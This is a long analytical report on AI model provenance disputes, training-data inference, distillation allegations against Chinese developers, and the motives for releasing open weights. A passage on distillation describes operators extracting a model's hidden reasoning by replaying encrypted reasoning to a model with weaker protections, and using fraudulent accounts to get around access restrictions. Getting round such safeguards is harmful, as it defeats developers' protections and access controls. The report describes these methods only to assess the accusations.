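South Korea's government is funding a competition to build an "independent" national AI model. Five teams were competing at the beginning of 2026, with the first evaluation due in mid-January. Upstage, one of the five, had just released Solar Open 100B, which its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the company had trained independently from the start, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*.

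On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which are part of the small layers that keep numbers within a workable range. KoreaTechDesk reported that their cosine similarity was 96.8%. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 100% means one list is a multiple of the other.

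A similarity of 96.8% sounds damning, but LayerNorm weights are usually positive and close in size, so two unrelated lists can score almost as high. Consider the lists 1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 4.00. Dividing by 4.16, the sum of the squares of either list, gives a cosine similarity of 96.2%. However, the first list's ups and downs don't predict the second's at all, and the ordinary correlation between them is exactly zero. In general, if the numbers in two long, unrelated lists typically vary by a fraction *c* around their average, the cosine similarity is about:

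1 / (1 + *c*²)

At *c* = 0.18, this comes to 96.9%, slightly more than the figure that Ko had presented as evidence of copying.

The accuser's own repository, *solar vs glm*, shows why controls matter. A correlation measure gave about 1.0 for GLM and INTELLECT, which is derived from GLM, and about 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. The repository concludes that LayerNorm comparisons alone cannot show whether one model derives from another and recommends other fingerprinting methods.

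Upstage held a verification meeting in Seoul to answer the accusation. Kim also denied taking another model's source code and altering its licence. According to Digital Today, he said Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face to make Solar Open easier to run, which the Apache licence permits. He said the company had since corrected the wording of its licence credit. As with Pangu, the reused code was not evidence that Upstage had reused another model's weights.

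The dispute was over within days. The science minister thanked both Kim and Ko, and an official in the president's office praised the "clean resolution", according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. These officials were responsible for the programme and had reason to want the dispute to end well, so their praise is not independent evidence. The accuser's retreat on the method is better evidence in Upstage's favour. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* reported that the industry wanted the government to set up a scientific and transparent system for checking such claims.

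Upstage had named a foreign base model before. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* page lists Mistral-7B as the base of SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage released in December 2023. Upstage normally built on other companies' models then, but the national programme made eligibility and public funding depend on training from scratch.

Another team in the programme, Naver Cloud, faced a narrower accusation in the same month. Outsiders found that the vision encoder in one of its models, which turns images into numbers the language model can process, closely matched Qwen's. Naver acknowledged using an outside encoder but said it had developed the core of the model itself. The government still dropped Naver in the first evaluation, ruling that the model did not meet its standard of independence. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much of a model a developer must train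 to call it its own.

### Two disputes from 2024

In May 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama 3-V, which they claimed was a cheap model that could interpret images almost as well as the leading closed ones. Users noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese start-up ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. The most convincing evidence came from the Chinese developers, who had trained their model to read characters on ancient bamboo slips, using scans they had not published. Llama 3-V could read the characters too and made similar mistakes. Because the scans were unpublished, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Two of Llama 3-V's developers apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

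Reflection 70B, released in September 2024, shows that a developer can name a base model and still mislead people. Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, presented it as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and the best open model in the world. Independent testers could not reproduce his scores with the published weights, which users found to be closer to Llama 3 than to Llama 3.1. Some users also suspected that the online version, which performed better, was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. His collaborator later denied using Claude and blamed a bug in the testing code for some of the scores, so it remains disputed which model ran the online version.

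### Developers who name the base

Many developers name their base model, which leaves outsiders less to uncover. AI Singapore, a national programme, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages and puts the base model in their names, as in Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. It did the same for a version built on Google's Gemma.

Rakuten's choice of base was not unusual, as several other Japanese developers have also built on foreign models. Rakuten compared its own model with two whose names identify their bases, GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B (OpenAI's gpt-oss) and ABEJA-QwQ32b (Qwen's QwQ-32B). Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Abeja, like Rakuten, received money from GENIAC. Of the ten companies in the programme that started from finished models, four used Chinese ones, according to HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*.

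Naming the base model also lets a developer show what its work added. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, disclosed that it had built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Xinhua reports that Harvey trained the model for about two months on roughly 1,750 simulated legal tasks, and that Tenet then fully completed nearly twice as many legal assignments as Kimi K3. Harvey made the comparison itself, but outsiders can at least repeat the Kimi K3 half of it. Cursor could have published the same kind of comparison when it launched Composer 2.

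Developers can disclose influences that no test of a model's weights would detect. Thinking Machines said that it had used Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models to write synthetic data for Inkling's first round of fine-tuning.

### Which clue worked?

| Model | What the developer said at first | Clue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Built on an unnamed open-source model | DeepSeek's name and dimensions in the configuration file | Rakuten added DeepSeek's copyright notice; the base is clear, though Rakuten's card doesn't name it |
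| Composer 2 | Cursor's own model, after "continued pretraining" | A model name in the programming interface | Cursor and Moonshot confirmed Kimi K2.5 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Trained independently on Huawei's chips | Similar spread of attention weights; Qwen's copyright line in the code | Huawei denied copying; unresolved |
| Solar Open 100B | Trained independently from the start | Similar LayerNorm weights | The evidence did not support the accusation |
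| Naver's model | Developed for the national programme | A close match between its vision encoder and Qwen's | Naver acknowledged the encoder and left the programme |
| Llama 3-V | An original model | Matching code; knowledge of unpublished training data | Developers apologised and withdrew it |
| Reflection 70B | Fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, with record scores | Scores that outsiders could not reproduce; weights closer to Llama 3 | Developer apologised; the online version remains disputed |
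| SEA-LION | Names Qwen as the base | None needed | No dispute |

The clues that led to admissions were mostly specific details, such as a name or private knowledge, that an unrelated model would be unlikely to have. A high similarity score can be equally strong evidence if the accuser shows how unrelated models score. The cases against Upstage and Huawei lacked a convincing comparison of this kind.

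False accusations can do harm even when they are quickly refuted. Ko's claim appeared two weeks before an evaluation that could have removed Upstage from a government programme, and the company had to defend itself in public over a holiday weekend. Upstage at least had a named accuser who published his method and could respond to corrections. Huawei's accuser was anonymous and the analysis is gone from GitHub, so Huawei has nobody to ask for a retraction if the claim was wrong.

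## Can outsiders tell what a model was trained on?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model learned from a particular text, but nobody can extract a list of the training data from the weights. Most of what the public knows about training data comes from developers' own documents and, since early 2026, from American companies' accusations that Chinese rivals trained models on answers from American models.

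### Why the weights contain no list

During training, software gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each token, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In simplified form, the weights after *T* batches are:

*w*ₜ = *w*₀ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ), with *t* = *T*

Training starts from an initial set of weights and corrects them using one batch of text after another. Someone who downloads the model gets only the final weights. Many different collections of text could have produced them, just as many different shopping baskets cost £50.

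The weights are also far too small to hold the training text. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, which would take up roughly 144 terabytes at four bytes per token. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes, about 2,700 times less.

### Memorised text

Models memorise some passages, usually ones that appear many times in the training data, such as software licences and famous poems. A tester can enter the opening of a passage and see whether the model continues it word for word.

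How much a match proves depends on how predictable the passage is. If a model that had never seen a text would guess each token correctly half the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right would be about one in a quadrillion, so a perfect match would be almost certain proof of exposure. If the text is a standard legal form and the model would guess each token correctly 98% of the time, the chance is 36%, and a match proves very little.

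Even a convincing match doesn't show where the developer got the text. A model that reproduces a page of a novel may have learned it from a pirated copy, a licensed one or fan sites that quote it. The evidence is strongest when few people had the text, as with the unpublished scans of bamboo slips that exposed Llama 3-V. Failure to reproduce a text is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models don't memorise most of their training data and developers can train them not to repeat long passages.

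### Membership tests

A membership test tries to establish whether a text was in the training set even if the model can't recite it. The simplest version measures the model's loss, which is how surprised the model is by the text on average:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

A model's loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each token before seeing it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.25 it is 1.39. Training lowers the loss on the texts used, so the tester treats texts with an unusually low loss as probable members of the training set.

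A model's loss on a text depends much more on how predictable the writing is than on whether the model was trained on it. A rental contract that wasn't in the training data can have a lower loss than a poem that was. A tester could correct for this with a second model that wasn't trained on the text, but few developers publish enough about their data for anyone to be sure of that. Training on a document also usually lowers its loss only slightly, because most documents appear only once or a few times among trillions of tokens.

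Testers also struggle to measure how often their test is wrong. They need some texts known to be in the training set and some known not to be, and for most models they have neither. A common substitute for the second group is articles published after the model's release, which it can't have seen. But newer articles mention new people and events, so a test that seems to detect training texts may only be separating old writing from new.

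These errors matter most when someone tests a whole archive. Suppose a newspaper believes its test flags 10% of the articles a model has seen and 5% of those it hasn't. If the test flags 6% of the archive, the newspaper would estimate that the model saw a fifth of its articles, since (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.2. But if the true rate of false flags is 6%, the correct estimate is zero, and the newspaper has no way to detect that one-point error.

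### Tracing data through documents

Developers' documents are usually more informative than such tests, but the information is scattered across papers, dataset pages and code. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, June 2026) presents ModSleuth, software that follows the references between them.

A dependency is any model or dataset that shaped another one. A direct dependency affected the training or the weights, for example by writing, filtering or scoring training data. An indirect dependency, such as a model used in evaluations, only influenced the developer's decisions.

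ModSleuth uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and works in four steps:

1. It collects the official papers, model cards, dataset pages and code for a release.
2. It lists the models and datasets named there and works out which version each name refers to. "Olmo 3 32B", for example, could mean several different sets of weights.
3. It records each dependency along with the passage that supports it, and flags contradictions for review.
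4. It repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found.

The researchers tested ModSleuth on four unusually well-documented releases, which were Ai2's Olmo 3 and DR Tulu, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that passed a check of the evidence, while the best general-purpose system, GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, found 314. Almost all of the gain came from the two largest releases. For DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46. Some chains of dependencies were eight steps long.

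Three of the examples show how a dependency can go unnoticed:

- **DR Tulu and Claude.** The main text of DR Tulu's paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models. An appendix mentions data from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. (A default setting is good evidence but not proof, since whoever ran the code could have changed it.)
- **SmolLM3 and Llama.** SmolLM3 learned partly from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Hugging Face selected the pages with a classifier that had learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's card doesn't mention Llama, whose licence bars users from improving other language models with its output. Whether ratings used in this way count as output is an open legal question.
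- **Olmo 3 and Qwen3.** Ai2 disclosed that it used Qwen3-32B as a judge. The training scripts show that the judge scored Olmo 3's answers to prompts with no checkable solution, so a Chinese model's preferences helped decide which answers an American model learned to give.

Tests on the weights would have missed all three. In a broader count of 1,654 dependencies, which includes findings shared between the four investigations, only 28 were links between weights, while 350 involved models or datasets used to write, filter or otherwise process training data. Some Nemotron models with no Qwen weights behave like Qwen, and training data written by Qwen might explain why. The documents give an example of such data, a mathematics dataset used to train Nemotron 3. Nvidia's page for the dataset lists two Qwen models among those that wrote it.

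The figures are less certain than they look. A second Claude model checked the evidence and may have made the same mistakes as the first. Nobody knows how many dependencies ModSleuth missed, because there is no complete list to check its results against. The researchers tried to make one by hand but gave up after spending many hours on a single model.

The researchers describe the results as a lower bound and warn against concluding that a model with few recorded dependencies really has few, since a developer could shorten its list by publishing less. The study does show that openness alone isn't enough for outsiders to tell what a model was trained on. The four releases come from some of the most forthcoming developers in the field, and in several cases the developers did not know about a dependency until the researchers asked.

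### The distillation allegations

ModSleuth finds only what developers declare, and a developer that broke another company's rules to get its data would be unlikely to declare it. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of breaking such rules through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation is a standard technique, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind, which the companies object to.

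On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American labs. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also wrote that Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had gone through resellers. It identified them from IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

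The accusations grew through the year. The table combines Anthropic's February figures, its June letter to two senators (reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*) and its September report (summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026)).

| Anthropic's accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
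|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
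| September 2026 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap but differ fivefold. Outsiders can't tell whether the traffic jumped in July or Anthropic had at first missed most of it.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of these firms' strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

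On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of involvement in a campaign to expose its models' hidden reasoning, which the models write before answering and OpenAI doesn't show to users. In one technique, operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got a model to decrypt it in another, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group.

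The campaign began on 1 July at a low level and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so most of this traffic came too late to be used in training it.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report's foreword attributes the evidence of fraudulent accounts to federal investigations. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, so the public can't tell how much their conclusion depends on the companies' own claims.

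### How the accused replied

Most of the accused companies said little in public. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) acknowledge in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June even from the state-run Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in the AI race.

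In reply to the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry's description of distillation is true, and Anthropic had made the same point. But it doesn't address the specific claim that the accused companies used false accounts to take answers they had no permission to use.

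Critics also accuse the American companies of double standards, because the companies have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission. That is relevant to how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not to whether the exchanges took place.

### What the accusers' records can and can't show

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but its post doesn't include logs or a list of accounts. It contains totals, descriptions of the methods and one sample prompt that "approximates" the real ones. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the account records, and nobody can reconstruct them from a released model.

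Even if the companies published the records, part of the question would remain open. The records could show who sent the prompts, although Anthropic describes one reseller that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Only the accused developer's training data could show whether the answers were used to train a released model. To learn how much they helped, someone would have to train the model again without them.

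The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they influenced a model. The September advisory mentions billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests very roughly 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba come to about 150 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the text Alibaba used for Qwen 3. But the same tokens could matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, because developers use far less data then. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A grade takes only a few tokens, but it determines which behaviour the training reinforces.

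Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on extracted capabilities goes well beyond its figures. The claim may be right, but Anthropic has an interest in it, because it uses the claim to argue for chip export controls it has long supported. Its most persuasive evidence is the MiniMax case. Anthropic reported that it was watching MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

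Agreement among several accusers adds some weight to their claims, but less than it seems to. Both companies have shared their findings with the government and other AI companies, so the agencies may be repeating some of the same evidence.

According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the paper "Stolen Thoughts", by eight researchers from seven institutions, showed that an outsider could obtain hidden reasoning by replaying the encrypted text to a weaker model with fewer protections. The paper suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to do this, and it also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. However, showing that the method works doesn't establish that a particular company used it.

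### Clues in the model's own answers

Users often try to settle the question by asking a model who made it. Some open-weight models have answered that they are ChatGPT or Claude, and people post screenshots of these answers as proof of distillation.

A more ordinary explanation is that the model learned to call itself ChatGPT from public web text. Since late 2022, people have published vast numbers of chatbot conversations on forums, in news articles and in free datasets. Many contain a sentence such as "I am ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI". A model trained to predict web text learns that chatbots usually introduce themselves this way, and it may do the same unless its developer trains it to give another name.

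Suppose that 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes give the wrong name for themselves, and that 40% of other models do too because of web data. (These percentages are invented, as nobody has measured the real ones.) Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model was distilled from ChatGPT should then raise that estimate only to 60% after seeing it give the wrong name. A correct name isn't strong evidence against distillation either, since a developer can easily delete a rival's name from the training data.

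Shared style is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's answers. A model may use the same phrases, bullet points and apologies as ChatGPT because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, on web pages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help, or on data from a supplier that also sells to OpenAI. Style is better evidence if it includes something that never appeared on the web. For example, a company could add a rare, harmless quirk to the answers it gives suspicious accounts, then look for that quirk in later models. If the company had recorded the quirk with a third party in advance, outsiders could repeat the test on the released weights.

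Test scores are another clue. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting security flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents this as support for the distillation allegations. A model that learned from another's answers might well have uneven skills, but so might one whose developer spent less on training it for cybersecurity. At least one other accused developer has a model without this weakness. Anthropic has also accused Z.ai of distillation, yet in September it warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

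Even OpenAI was cautious about judging how Kimi K3 was trained from the model alone. In July its president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that the model was distilled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

### A developer that disclosed its teachers

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, voluntarily named Kimi K2.5 as a source of Inkling's fine-tuning data in its technical notes for the model, according to Xinhua. This kind of information is missing from these disputes over training data. Without the disclosure, any resemblance to Kimi in Inkling's answers would have had several possible explanations.

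Thinking Machines risked little by disclosing this, because Moonshot gives Kimi's weights away. A company that disclosed collecting Claude's answers through false accounts would be admitting to a breach of contract. Developers are therefore likely to name the teacher models they were allowed to use, but a list of permitted teachers may be incomplete.

Thinking Machines also can't vouch for what its teacher model, Kimi K2.5, was trained on. Only Moonshot could document that. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, which Anthropic's figures don't establish, some of what Inkling learned came indirectly from Claude.

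## What do release practices show about why a developer gives its weights away?

A developer that publishes its weights lets competitors use a model it paid to train. Outsiders can't learn its reasons from the files, so they infer them from the licence, which models the company releases and when, its prices and owners, and what its executives and government have said about open models.

A licence shows who the developer expects will pay, and a change in its terms suggests that the developer's plans have changed. Withholding a model loses the developer users, and releasing it can reduce sales, so either choice reveals something about its priorities. Ownership and funding records show who could influence a company but not whether they did. Executives give reasons that suit their audience, though a share prospectus deserves more trust than an interview because investors can sue over false statements.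 Policy documents show what officials want companies to do. Any of this evidence helps to distinguish two motives only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

### How Alibaba released Qwen

Alibaba has given away many small and medium-sized Qwen models, most of them under Apache 2.0. Some others came under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement*, which requires the owner of a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Alibaba charged developers who ran the models on its cloud but mostly charged nothing to those who ran them in their own data centres, according to Habertürk's *Alibaba’dan açık kaynak yapay zekada yeni dönem*. Free weights may therefore have been advertising for the cloud service. But Alibaba could have released the same models under the same licences to impress researchers or please Beijing.

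From January 2025, Alibaba offered its strongest models, the Max line, only through its API and chat app, as DeepLearning.AI recounts in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. This is better evidence of motive, because if Alibaba had mainly wanted prestige or the widest possible use abroad, it would have had good reason to release its best work. It probably expected to earn more by selling access, although it could also have held the models back for safety reasons.

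Alibaba changed course in July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights later. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, sold early access at a tenth of the standard price and said the weights would follow. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba was partly trying to disrupt Moonshot's momentum, because Moonshot was using the period before the weights came out to turn interest into paying customers.

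That is plausible, but the date has other explanations. Alibaba might have announced a new model at the conference regardless of what Moonshot did. On the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, 29 countries also signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-backed AI organisation in Shanghai, so the timing could also suggest a diplomatic motive.

The weights Alibaba published in August were a reduced version of the product. They handle only text, while the cloud version also accepts images and video, and they don't support the full context of a million tokens. Qwen's page for the weights recommends Alibaba's cloud service to users who don't want to run their own servers, and lists its extra features. Few users could do without such a service, because 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 4.8 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight. The organisations best able to use the free files are therefore companies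 that rent out models to others.

Alibaba wants large companies that sell services based on its Max model to pay for it. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that any business selling access to the model or an AI work assistant built on it needs a separate licence once its total revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model, and Kimi K2.5's licence uses the same two figures. The licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next includes both the separate licence requirement and the credit clause. Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B with all its features under Apache 2.0.

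Moonshot had gone further with Kimi K3. Companies that sell access to K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales must reach a commercial agreement, and Habertürk reported that Moonshot had asked for up to 30% of K3 revenue in some of these agreements. Paddy Srinivasan, head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, calls this the familiar "freemium" model of open-source software, in which the basic product is free and heavy users pay.

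The new licence is good evidence that Alibaba wants money from companies that resell its flagship, but weak evidence of what it originally intended. The company may have planned from the start to charge once people relied on Qwen, or copied Moonshot's terms when it saw that they worked. Since the separate agreements are private, outsiders can't tell how much Alibaba charges or whether it offers some customers easier terms.

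### Reputation, market share and chips

Reputation is one reason to give weights away. In People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that developers worldwide now use Chinese open models as benchmarks and that foreign institutions study them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that publishing openly earned his company respect and made it more attractive to talented people. Outsiders would need hiring records to check whether this works, but they can see whether a company documents its models well enough to impress researchers. The detailed Qwen 3 report fits this motive, while Qwen3.8-Max fits it poorly because it came out without a report or a model card.

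Chinese developers also have a shortage of chips, and open weights let other companies supply the computing power to run their models. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand for Kimi K3 strained its capacity, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Anyone who runs K3 on their own chips uses none of Moonshot's. Transformer also describes leaked remarks in which Liang told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. Open weights don't solve the shortage of training chips, because developers still need them for each new model.

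Releasing weights may indirectly help a developer improve its models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. The commission wrote that open development lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Foreign use contributes less to this cycle than the description suggests, because a foreign bank that runs Qwen on its own machines sends Alibaba no usage data unless someone deliberately shares it. Alibaba can still learn from published derivatives, bug reports and software that others write to make the model faster.

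A new American rule may provide only a limited test of the chip explanation. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has restricted overseas data centres that remotely supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on such centres than other Chinese developers do. If a shortage of chips drives openness, these two should now rely even more on outsiders to run their models. But the rule may also slow training. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all overseas computing power. Fewer releases from Moonshot would therefore be weak evidence of a change in its motive.

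### The House committees' case

American critics often see a third motive, a plan by the Chinese state to make other countries depend on its technology. The fullest statement of this view is a joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, which their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released on 20 November 2026. The committees call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and say that China has begun to collect the profits. The press release, the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), said that China was "trying to get U.S. companies addicted" to its models.

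The chairmen's foreword gives five main pieces of evidence:

- The State Council, China's cabinet, has given orders to build up open-source AI so that it gains "international influence".
- A state academy's researchers have written about pairing cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".
- Leading developers are making heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power.
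- New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.
- Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The State Council's order is strong evidence that the Chinese government wants influence through open models, but not that Alibaba or Moonshot releases them for that reason. The academy's phrase comes closest to describing a plan to create dependence, but researchers can recommend or admire a policy without having the power to make it. Support from a state fund would be stronger evidence if the money depended on releasing weights, since Chinese state funds invest in many technology companies. AI start-ups elsewhere also lose money while they grow.

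Low prices fit both a state-funded campaign to undercut competitors and ordinary competition. Alibaba's price list is a partial check. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Qwen3.8 costs 12 yuan (about $1.70) per million input tokens and 36 yuan (about $5.10) per million output tokens in China. Abroad, it costs $2 and $6, about 18% more. A company selling at a loss to make foreigners dependent would be more likely to charge them less than Chinese customers. Both prices could still be below Alibaba's costs, which it doesn't publish.

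The chairmen had reached much of their conclusion before they gathered the evidence. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reported that when they opened the inquiry, Garbarino said China was working to embed "CCP-aligned technology" in American software and warned of long-term dependence. As customers, the companies they questioned (Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere) could explain that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, but they had no special knowledge of why Alibaba or Moonshot had released them. The committees may have learned more from the classified briefings than they can publish.

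Outside experts disagree about the report's value. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said China was using its traditional mix of state policy and capital to destroy competition. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks but takes dependence seriously. He thinks the greater danger is that Chinese models win because they are cheap and good enough, which could happen whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

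### Zhipu's links to the state

Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai, is the committees' most serious example. The report has an annex on Zhipu and the cyber force of China's military, the People's Liberation Army. According to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, the committees found that people connected to a military hacking unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters. Seyfferth (2026), on the German site Dr. Web, relays a Bloomberg report that four of Zhipu's founders had worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that Britain's security service, MI5, considers close to the intelligence services.

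The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in 2025, so the company can't buy advanced American chips without US government permission. Zhipu says the decision has no factual basis. It said in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing that it had not bought export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023. CNN has since published research by the American firm Tesari that links Zhipu to a Chinese cloud company whose chips come mostly from Nvidia. CNN could not confirm which chips Zhipu used or whether it had obtained them legally. Both accounts could be accurate if Zhipu rents computing power instead of buying chips.

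These records give an American agency reason to be careful about doing business with Zhipu, but they are weaker evidence of why it publishes weights. A visit shows contact, and the public account doesn't explain what the visitors wanted. If China's military wanted an advantage from the hacking ability of Zhipu's models, publishing the weights would give its opponents the same ability. The Entity List also gives Zhipu a commercial reason to publish weights, since a company that struggles to get chips benefits when foreign firms run its models on their own chips.

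American officials suspect that attackers used a hacking tool called Artex to break into an unclassified network that the CIA uses. The FBI has said that Artex can use several AI models, including Zhipu's. Anyone can download Zhipu's models, so an attacker's choice of them isn't evidence that Zhipu intended the attack.

### Does Beijing have a single policy?

Chinese officials seem to differ on what to do with open models, a question Homeland Security News Wire says Beijing is answering "not with one voice". Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions. The planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. The same article still describes the models as a source of power, because an organisation that spreads them abroad could later ration them.

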